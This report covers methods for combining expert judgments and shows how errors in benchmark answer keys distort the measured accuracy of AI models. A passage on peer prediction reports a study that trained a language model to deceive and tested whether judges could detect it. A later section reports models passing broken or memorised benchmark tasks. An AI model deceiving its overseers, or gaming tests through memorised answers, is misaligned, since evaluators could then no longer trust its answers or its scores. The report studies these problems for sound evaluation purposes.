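An evaluator needs a rule for combining experts' answers into one reference label, whether she weights the experts equally or by performance. Different rules can produce different labels, and every rule relies on assumptions about how the experts' errors are related.

### Pooling probabilities and intervals

Suppose two cardiologists put the chance that a model's diagnosis is right at 90% and 60%. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which gives 75%. Log-odds pooling converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back:

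pooled odds = √(9 × 1.5) ≈ 3.67, so pooled probability = 3.67/4.67 ≈ 0.79

The rules differ more when one expert is nearly certain. If the second cardiologist had said 0.1%, linear pooling would give 45% and log-odds pooling 9%. If one expert answers exactly zero, the log-odds pool is zero, whatever the others say.

*Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) reviews the theory. Linear pooling is the only rule under which the group's probability for an event depends on nothing except the members' probabilities for that event. But its answer depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose a scan result is four times as likely if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong. If the cardiologists update first, they move from 90% and 60% to 97.3% and 85.7%, which average 91.5%. If the analyst first averages their original probabilities to get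 75% and then updates, she gets 92.3%. Log-odds pooling gives 93.6% in either order.

For numerical answers, some analysts average the experts' percentiles. Suppose two cardiologists estimate the percentage of patients who will faint in the month after a valve replacement, and their 90% intervals are [0, 1] and [10, 11]. Averaging the endpoints gives [5, 6], so the combined forecast puts most of its probability on values that both experts consider very unlikely. Logarithmic pooling gives the same interval if both experts' beliefs follow bell curves. Linear pooling keeps both peaks, and its 90% interval runs from just above 0 to just below 11.

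Averaging the endpoints makes sense if one expert habitually guesses too low and the other too high, but it makes little sense if they believe in different mechanisms. If the first thinks the valve caused the faints and the second thinks the cause was a reflex that surgery will not change, one of them is probably nearly right, and the two peaks in the combined distribution preserve that information.

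Percentile averaging also produces an interval as wide as the experts' average interval, so it preserves their overconfidence. Linear pooling widens the interval when experts disagree. This widening may help explain why equally weighted distributions were close to calibrated on Cooke's panels, even though most individual experts were not.

### When to push a pooled probability further

Extremising means moving a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, the pooled probability for estimates of 90% and 60% rises from 79% to 93%.

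That would be correct if both cardiologists were calibrated, they had seen separate evidence, and half of such diagnoses were right to begin with. Bayes' theorem then multiplies their odds, giving 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, or 93%. If they had read the same notes and scan, the second opinion would add little, and a should be close to 1. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes plain log-odds averaging as the recommended standard for calibrated, independent judgments. It also calls this averaging a form of extremising, because it usually gives a more extreme answer than linear pooling. But under the three assumptions above, plain averaging is not extreme enough, since it gives 79% rather than 93%.

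Extremising can also move the pooled estimate in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose only 20% of a model's diagnoses in some field are right, and two experts with separate evidence each raise that to 40% for a particular diagnosis. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.67, so the combined probability should be 64%. Extremising away from 50% would instead lower the pooled figure to 31%. An analyst should therefore extremise away from the base rate.

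Extremising is also risky when experts are overconfident. If an expert is right only 70% of the time when she says 90%, extremising makes her error worse. An analyst with enough past questions can choose the extremising factor that would have worked best on them.

### Weighting yes-or-no votes

Experts who label a reply as safe or unsafe often give no probability, but the analyst may know how accurate each expert is. Suppose expert i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever label is true, the two labels are equally common, and the experts err independently. A vote for "unsafe" then multiplies the odds that the reply is unsafe by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for "safe" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, with weights

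wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

For accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker experts together cannot outvote the best one, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right when the best expert has at least one ally who is also right, or when both weaker experts are right without her:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792

The majority is therefore right only 79% of the time, and the evaluator would do better to ask the best expert alone.

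The weights need not be exact. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, consider five experts with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority vote is right 82% of the time, and a vote with ideal weights is right 90% of the time. If the person setting the weights is right only 60% of the time and judges the experts by how often they agree with her, the weighted vote's accuracy is still 89.8%. For numerical estimates with independent, unbiased errors, Martini and Sprenger describe a proof that any weights between equal and ideal do better than equal weights.

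Extreme weights are riskier. An expert who answers all 20 seed questions correctly would get an infinite weight if the analyst estimated her accuracy at 100%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to her record lowers the estimate to 21/22 and her weight to about 3.

### Experts who share mistakes

All these gains shrink when experts trained on the same textbooks make the same mistakes. If n experts' numerical errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

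n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts carry the information of about 2.7 independent ones. A hundred experts carry that of about 3.3, and no number of them can do better.

A majority vote improves accuracy less when experts tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If two of them always give the same answer, they always win the vote, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

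Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both are fooled is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two doctors who each accept 10% of false diagnoses would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, and 3.7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

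The formula also shows why variety alone may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of language models using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, choosing the two models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose slightly. A more accurate second judge can help more than a less similar one. Gorbett and colleagues also cite work by Kohli in which a panel of nine frontier models provided about as much information as two independent votes. In the formula for averages, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44.

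### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The rules so far combine answers that experts have already given. Three well-known procedures let experts revise their answers after hearing from one another.

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them. The experts then answer again, and the cycle repeats until they agree or stop changing their minds. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can't defer to a famous colleague, but they also can't easily ask what a colleague meant.

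In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts work towards a shared judgment in a facilitated meeting. They first review a written summary of the evidence, then privately state values such as a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's values and shows the curves side by side. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reports that this kind of visual feedback has proved helpful. After the experts discuss why their curves differ, they agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. The facilitator fits a final curve to that judgment, shows the group what the curve implies, and adjusts it if they object.

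IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes how to use it to estimate the probability of an event. Each expert researches the question alone and states a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best estimate, in that order, so that the best estimate does not anchor the other two. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them, in person or online, with a facilitator. They don't have to agree. Each gives a second estimate privately, and the analyst combines these with whatever weights she prefers.

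### Whether discussion improves accuracy

Hanea and colleagues report that answers in Delphi studies often improve over successive rounds, but that experts can converge without becoming more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on showing experts each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

IDEA was tested in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, answered 155 questions on world events. Most people's average Brier scores improved after discussion, and they became more confident. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so a second attempt might have helped by itself.

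Individual scores are also imperfect evidence, because they can improve when a group merely converges. Suppose four experts estimate 10, 20, 30 and 60, and the truth is 25. Their average error is 15, and their mean estimate is 30. If each moves halfway to the mean without learning anything, the estimates become 20, 25, 30 and 45. The average error falls to 7.5, but the mean is still 30. Brier scores behave similarly. An evaluator who uses only the pooled answer should therefore compare the pooled answers from before and after discussion.

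Some of the tournament evidence favours discussion. Participants who posted more comments and shared more sources had better scores, although this may be because better forecasters take part more. Hanea and colleagues cite their own earlier analysis, which found that participants' answers were no more correlated after discussion than before. Discussion does not always bring answers closer together, since it did not raise overall agreement among the researchers who labelled TASTE.

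### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

When an evaluator has no known answers, she can try to infer who is reliable from how the experts agree and disagree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method for conflicting entries in patient records. It alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates of each expert's error rates to work out how likely each label is for each item:

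P(label k | votes) ∝ (share of items with label k) × Π P(expert's vote | label k)

The second step treats those probabilities as partial answers and uses them to re-estimate the error rates and the share of each label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators have different systematic biases.

Suppose doctors X, Y and Z mark 100 replies as safe or unsafe. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the two labels are equally common and that each doctor has a single accuracy for both. The analyst begins by treating the majority as correct, which makes X 82% accurate and the others 76%. The table shows how likely the method then considers the majority to be right, and what it concludes after many rounds:

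| Votes | Replies | Majority right, first round | Majority right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 34 | 98% | 95% |
| X differs from Y and Z | 18 | 69% | 20% |
| Y differs from X and Z | 24 | 82% | 90% |
| Z differs from X and Y | 24 | 82% | 90% |

After the first round, the estimated accuracies are 78% for X and 70% for each of the other two experts. They eventually settle at 90% for X and 60% for each of the others. The method then uses X's label on the 18 replies where the others outvote her, and gets 90% of all the labels right, compared with 79% for the majority vote.

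It can do this because Y and Z agree with each other on only 52 replies, while X agrees with each of them on 58. If two doctors with accuracies x and y err independently, then

2 × (share of agreement) − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1)

Combining the three pairs gives (2x − 1)² = (0.16 × 0.16)/0.04 = 0.64, so X's accuracy is either 90% or 10%. The votes alone don't determine which. As *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, the analyst has to assume that a particular annotator is informative. With so few items, the estimate is also sensitive to small changes in agreement. If Y and Z had agreed on 56 replies, X's estimated accuracy would have been only 73%.

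*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which Dawid–Skene labels were 88.2% accurate with three annotators per item, compared with 81.2% for majority votes. Part of that advantage came from two simulated annotators who were usually wrong. When they were replaced with mediocre ones, the gap narrowed, with Dawid–Skene at 88.7% and majority vote at 85.4%.

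One of the two assumptions that matter most for expert panels is that each item has a single true label, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out. If psychiatrists disagree about whether a reply must include a reminder that it came from an AI, the method assigns a high error rate to those who apply the less common standard.

The other assumption is that experts err independently once the true label is given. Suppose Y and Z judge 100 patients' heart valves by pressure and miss the same 30 severe cases, like the two cardiologists who misread patients with weak hearts. X uses a CT scan and gets every patient right. Y and Z agree on all 100 patients, and X agrees with each of them on 70. The formula now gives

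(2x − 1)² = (0.4 × 0.4)/1 = 0.16, so x = 0.7

(2y − 1)² = (0.4 × 1)/0.4 = 1, so y = 1

The method concludes that Y and Z are perfect and X is 70% accurate, which is exactly backwards.

### Asking experts to predict one another

Expert X might know that most of her colleagues rely on pressure. An evaluator can use that knowledge by asking each expert to give a diagnosis and predict how the others will vote.

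*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if it is not the capital, and 90% would if it is. People who know those figures but are unsure of the answer will predict a yes vote between the two. If 60% actually say yes, "no" has received more votes than predicted, so the method chooses "no", which is correct (the capital is Harrisburg).

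The rule can correct the heart valve panel's majority vote. For one of the 30 patients, two of the three doctors (67%) vote "not severe". If Y and Z predict that 95% of cardiologists will vote "not severe", and X predicts 80%, the average prediction is 90%. "Severe" then gets 33% of the votes, more than the predicted 10%, so the rule selects it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, with dermatologists judging the lesions. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The art professionals' answers showed most clearly why a majority can do worse than its members. Each professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised this only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted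 that shared knowledge once for each voter.

The rule assumes that people who know the right answer also know how common the wrong one is. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes a tendency that works against this, which is that people expect others to choose as they do. In one study, students who were willing to wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus predicted that 61% of others would too, while those who refused predicted 30%. If people made similar predictions about Philadelphia, the average forecast for "yes" would be 0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 30, or about 49%. The actual 60% would exceed that forecast, so the rule would choose "yes", which is wrong. The rule also fails if nobody on the panel knows the truth.

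Peer prediction uses a similar idea to reward honest answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

An answer that raises the predicted probability from 50% to 80% earns ln 1.6, or 0.47, while an uninformative answer earns nothing on average.

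Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. By contrast, models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

The theory assumes that participants share the same expectations about how their answers are related, or that the pool is large and varied. It covers one participant deceiving alone but leaves open what happens when several collude. Experts who share a misconception can have an effect similar to collusion without planning it. Y's labels predict Z's perfectly, so both could earn high scores for the 30 missed cases.

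In a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues give an example of a shared mistake that reached the answer key of the 1982 SAT exam. Students had to say how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, so the answer is four. Someone who knows why the answer is four can predict that others will say three, but they are unlikely to predict her answer. An evaluator could look for this imbalance among human graders, but no one could learn from a bare answer of "four" why the others were wrong.

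### Checking experts for contradictions

Consistency checks assume less about the experts. If two experts disagree, they cannot both be perfect. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to work out which combinations of expert accuracies are possible, using only how often each expert gave each label.

In one example, MT-Bench's creators and GPT-4 judged the same 25 comparisons between two models' outputs. The creators preferred the first output 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. The smaller counts for each label, 4, 10 and 3, add up to 17, so no answer key could make both judges more than 17/25, or 68%, accurate on every label. An evaluator who required 70% on every label would know that at least one judge had failed, though not which one. These counts allow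 more than the 46% limit Corrada-Emmanuel gives. If the true counts were 6, 15 and 4, both judges could be at least two-thirds right on every label.

The check assumes that a correct answer key exists, and it cannot catch judges who agree and are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues exposed some of these cases by asking two judges separately about opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", exactly one of which is true. If both judges accept both claims, they share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method could prove that at least 11% were. The method misses judges who accept the false claim and reject the true one, as Y and Z would if asked whether a weak heart's valve was severely narrowed.

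### What a few known answers add

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without an assumption about how judges' errors depend on one another, a panel's votes alone are compatible with any true share of positive cases, from none to all. Assuming that the votes tend to point in the right direction does not help, because they could still contain no information. The paper is about language models, but the proof applies equally to people.

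Outside evidence about the panel's error rates narrows the range. If a panel marks a share m of replies as unsafe, flags at least a share a of the truly unsafe ones, and clears at least a share b of the safe ones, the true share of unsafe replies lies between

(m + b − 1)/b and m/a

Suppose a panel of experts flags 40% of replies as unsafe, and a check against known outcomes shows that the panel flags at least 80% of unsafe replies and clears at least 90% of safe ones. Then between 33% and 50% of the replies are unsafe, however strongly the experts' errors are correlated. This holds only if the panel's error rates on the checked replies also apply to the rest.

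## Errors in expert answer keys and their effect on measured accuracy

In 2025 and 2026, auditors rechecked the answer keys of several well-known AI benchmarks. They found errors in a large share of the questions, even in mathematics and programming, where answers should be easiest to verify.

### What the audits found

A typical problem in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath takes a specialist researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a program compares each model's answer with the key. Epoch AI, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, reports in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that on June 12, 2026, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the total.

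Epoch AI's estimate of the error rate in FrontierMath rose after it began using AI to help review the problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

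A small early review had given a better indication of how common errors were than the 2% figure, which counted only the errors somebody had happened to notice. According to systems-analysis.ru, the review covered 35 problems and found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. If those were eight different problems, the error rate in the sample was 23%, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 10% to 40%.

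Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields. FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers with published research. It judged about 29% of those answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

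The benchmark's developers give lower figures. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall and 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if an answer counts as disputed when only one reviewer disagrees, so the choice of rule may explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The two teams also measured different things, because an expert can reject an answer that no published paper contradicts.

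In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 unresolved. Many revisions fixed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left unresolved did not all have wrong answers. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on questions whose problem or answer changed and by 10 points overall, which implies that about 26% of the questions had such a change.

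Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, reviewers rejected 66% of the explanations and 38% of the answers, although some explanations failed only because they skipped steps or contained garbled notation. Grading ignores the explanations, so their errors don't affect models' scores, but they would matter if an evaluator used the explanations to judge models' reasoning.

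One of the revised questions concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, as the method's theory implies. The rounding differences are real, so an engineer could defend the original answer as a description of actual hardware. Auditors' corrections like this one are also expert judgments, and some may be wrong.

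Programming benchmarks grade a model's code by running tests that people wrote. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects, and three engineers reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and in another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task had not mentioned.

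For example, the tests for one task require a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a model that writes a working function under any other name fails. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the engineers audited. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because they did not audit the other 362.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review found 27% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 34%.

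### How errors get into a key

Reviewers often have little time. For Humanity's Last Exam, they spent three to five minutes on each question and did not have to check its full accuracy. In that time, a reviewer can notice a badly worded question but not solve one chosen for being hard.

Experts have trouble confirming one another's answers. GPQA, a 2023 benchmark, has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field chose the answer in the key 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields, who could search the web, chose it 34% of the time. The experts' remaining mismatches could be their own errors or errors in the key, and the percentages do not show which.

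A question's author may also assume something without noticing that the text omits it. In one public FrontierMath problem, the text did not match the question the author intended. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had correctly solved the problem as written. Presumably they were marked wrong. The faulty programming tests have a similar origin, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, for colleagues who already knew the background.

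Selecting questions that models fail makes errors in the answer key more common. Phan and colleagues kept a question only if leading models failed it, intending to ensure that the questions were hard. But a model can also fail a question it answered correctly if the key is wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them (5%). The developers give the questions to a model and discard each one where the model's answer matches the key. If the model answers 90% of the questions correctly, it matches the key on 855 of the 950 questions with correct keyed answers, which leaves 95. Assume the model never gives the same wrong answer as the expert on the other 50, so all 50 stay. The finished benchmark has 145 questions, and the key is wrong for 34% of them.

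| Questions the model can truly answer | Correct keys kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of kept keys that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The better the model used for filtering, the larger the share of wrong keys among the remaining questions. The filter removes a wrong key only when the model makes the same mistake as the expert. Even if human reviewers removed half of the 50 wrong keys, the third benchmark would still have 25 wrong keys among 120 questions, or 21%.

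OpenAI's audit had a similar selection effect because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. That probably explains much of the difference between the 59.4% error rate it found and the 16% minimum for the whole benchmark.

### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Suppose every question has two possible answers, such as safe or unsafe. Let a be the share of questions the model truly gets right and r the share for which the key is right. The model earns a mark when both are right or when both are wrong, since with only two options they then give the same answer. If their errors are independent, its measured accuracy is

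m = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

With r = 0.8, a perfect model scores 0.80. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

| True accuracy | Score if 95% of the key is right | Score if 80% of the key is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.77 could therefore belong to an excellent model graded with the worse key or to a mediocre one graded with the better key. Errors in the key also shrink the gaps between models, because the formula can be rewritten as

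m = (1 − r) + a(2r − 1)

The measured difference in accuracy is the true difference multiplied by 2r − 1, which is 0.6 when r = 0.8. A true lead of five percentage points is then measured as three. To detect the lead as reliably as with a perfect key, an evaluator would need at least 2.8 times as many questions (1/0.6²).

An evaluator who knows r can solve the equation for the model's true accuracy:

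a = (m + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

If r = 0.8, a measured accuracy of 0.74 implies a true accuracy of 0.54/0.6, or 0.90. Small errors in the estimate of r change this result considerably. The same score would imply a true accuracy of 0.84 if r were 0.85, and 0.98 if r were 0.75. Published estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam differ by more than these values of r do. At r = 0.5, the key is no better than a coin toss, and the score provides no information about the model.

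When a question has many possible answers, as in FrontierMath, a wrong answer from the model will rarely match a wrong key by chance. The second term is then close to zero, so m ≈ ar and a ≈ m/r. If 80% of the keys are correct (r = 0.8), a model that is right 95% of the time would score about 76%.

### When the experts who wrote the key disagree

The formula uses one value of r for the whole test, but keys are usually more reliable on some questions than on others. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) study keys that record the majority opinion of several experts. They assume a new expert will agree with the majority as often as the original experts did, so her expected score on a question equals the share of original experts who voted for the majority answer.

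If that share is 60% on every question, she has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100. If it is 90%, her chance is above 99%. A low score may therefore reflect disputed questions rather than a lack of skill.

Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had set the answer key, and three others took the test alongside several models. These three averaged 95% accuracy where the five had agreed almost completely, and 63% where the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

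The gap between radiologists and models also depended on whether the key-setters agreed. On images where they agreed about whether the patient had a support device, the radiologists' F1 score was 0.98 and the leading models were more than 20 points behind. Where they disagreed, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at about 0.76. Earlier studies had combined all the images and found nearly equal scores over five conditions (0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists), which made the model look as good as an expert.

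Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for each level of agreement, which would have exposed the models' weakness on clear X-rays. But the method still treats the majority as correct, so it can't detect mistakes like the two cardiologists' misjudgment of the same 30 heart valves. Those 30 patients would all be in the group with the highest agreement, where a reader would trust the scores most. The method also marks a model wrong for correctly reading a disputed image that three of the five radiologists misread.

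### Mistakes that the model and the key share

Independence is the formula's weakest assumption. Models learn from text that experts wrote, so they may also learn experts' misconceptions. Suppose a key is wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Model | Truly right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 80 |
| Right on 95, with errors independent of the key's | 95 | 77 |
| Wrong on 10, all of them questions where the key is wrong | 90 | 90 |
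| Wrong on the same 20 as the key | 80 | 100 |

Suppose experts write the answer key for a 100-question test and get 20 answers wrong. A model that repeats all their mistakes scores 100 and outranks a model that answers every question correctly, which scores 80. If developers improved the first model so that it answered 10 of those 20 questions correctly, its score would drop to 90.

The overlap doesn't have to be complete to change the ranking. If the model's errors and the key's have a correlation of ρ, measured accuracy becomes

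m = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) + 2ρ√(a(1 − a)r(1 − r))

A model with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.74 on this key if its errors are independent of the key's errors, but about 0.81 if the two have a correlation of 0.3. That is higher than the 0.80 a perfect model would score. An evaluator who put 0.81 into the inverse formula would get a true accuracy of 1.02 and could tell that something was wrong, because accuracy cannot exceed 1. With a correlation of 0.1, the formula would give 0.94, which looks plausible but is four percentage points too high.

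Models have matched faulty keys in practice. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to pass from their descriptions alone. One task's tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name, so it added one. All three models that OpenAI probed, from three different companies, could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. Their scores therefore partly measured what they had seen in training. Training on the experts' own labels could have a similar effect.

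The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, which rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, also suggests that models can pass broken tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

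### Models that are more accurate than the experts

When a model is much weaker than the experts, most of its lost marks are its own fault. This changes as it improves. With a key that is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and independent errors, the mismatches in every 100 questions divide as follows:

| Model's true accuracy | Mismatches with the key | Model wrong | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
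| 0.60 | 44 | 32 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 23 | 4 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

When the model is as accurate as the key, half of the mismatches are the key's mistakes. When the model is 95% accurate, about five in six are. A developer who studied this model's apparent errors would mostly be studying the experts' errors, and training the model to match the key in these cases would make it less accurate.

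The same key can therefore be good enough for one generation of models and not for the next. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, every model tested solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Even if 42% of the keys were wrong, a model with a measured score of 2% would have had a true accuracy of about 3.4%. By June 2026, the best model scored about 88% on the corrected version of the hardest tier. Epoch AI had corrected or removed 19 of that tier's original 50 problems. On the original version, a model that solved every sound problem but was marked wrong on those 19 could have scored at most 62%.

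A stronger model can also appear badly calibrated. Suppose it is 95% sure of each answer to a set of yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. If the answer key is right on 80% of those questions, the model scores 77% and seems overconfident by 18 points.

### How scores and rankings changed after the corrections

Zhai and colleagues re-tested leading models with the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the percentage correct for six of them, first on all questions in the test and then only on those with a changed problem or answer:

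| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The models' overall ranking stayed the same, but some of the gaps between them changed considerably. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 5.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.4 behind. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The models also looked less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error on those questions (lower is better) fell from 63 to 28.

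After the corrections, every model did better on the changed questions than on the test as a whole. Selection would produce this pattern, because a filter that removes easy questions keeps those with wrong keys. The revisions may also have made unclear questions easier. Another possibility is that the new key favours answers that models tend to give, since Zhai and colleagues used several AI models to check answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but a misconception shared by the models could still have influenced them.

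These results also show the limits of the simple correction m/r. If 26% of the keys had been wrong, Gemini 3 Pro's original score of 40.4% would imply a true accuracy of about 55%, but it scored 48.2% on the revised test. The model had already matched the original key on 19% of the changed questions, so those changes could not have turned a wrong mark into a right one.

The consultancy Digital Applied relays a statement from Epoch AI's newsletter that FrontierMath scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar. It also reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest tier. The corrections can hardly explain all of that rise. The 35% score corresponds to 17 of the tier's 48 private problems. Even if the model had failed all 12 corrected problems before and solved them all afterwards, and had also failed the seven problems Epoch AI removed, it would have reached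 only 29 out of 41, or 71%. The two scores come from different sources, so differences in how the testers ran the model probably contributed.

The rankings stayed stable, as the formula predicts when errors are independent and the key is right more than half the time. This suggests that none of these models had gained much by sharing the key's mistakes. But on most of these questions, sharing a mistake would mean producing the same wrong number or phrase as the expert. Shared mistakes are much more likely when the only choices are safe and unsafe, or when a whole profession believes the same wrong explanation. Mathematicians could also work out which FrontierMath answers were wrong, whereas an auditor in 1985 who asked more cardiologists whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives would probably have left the wrong answer in the key.

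## Expert error in training and scalable oversight

A model trained on faulty expert labels can learn the mistakes in them, whereas grading a model against the same labels makes its score wrong but doesn't change the model.

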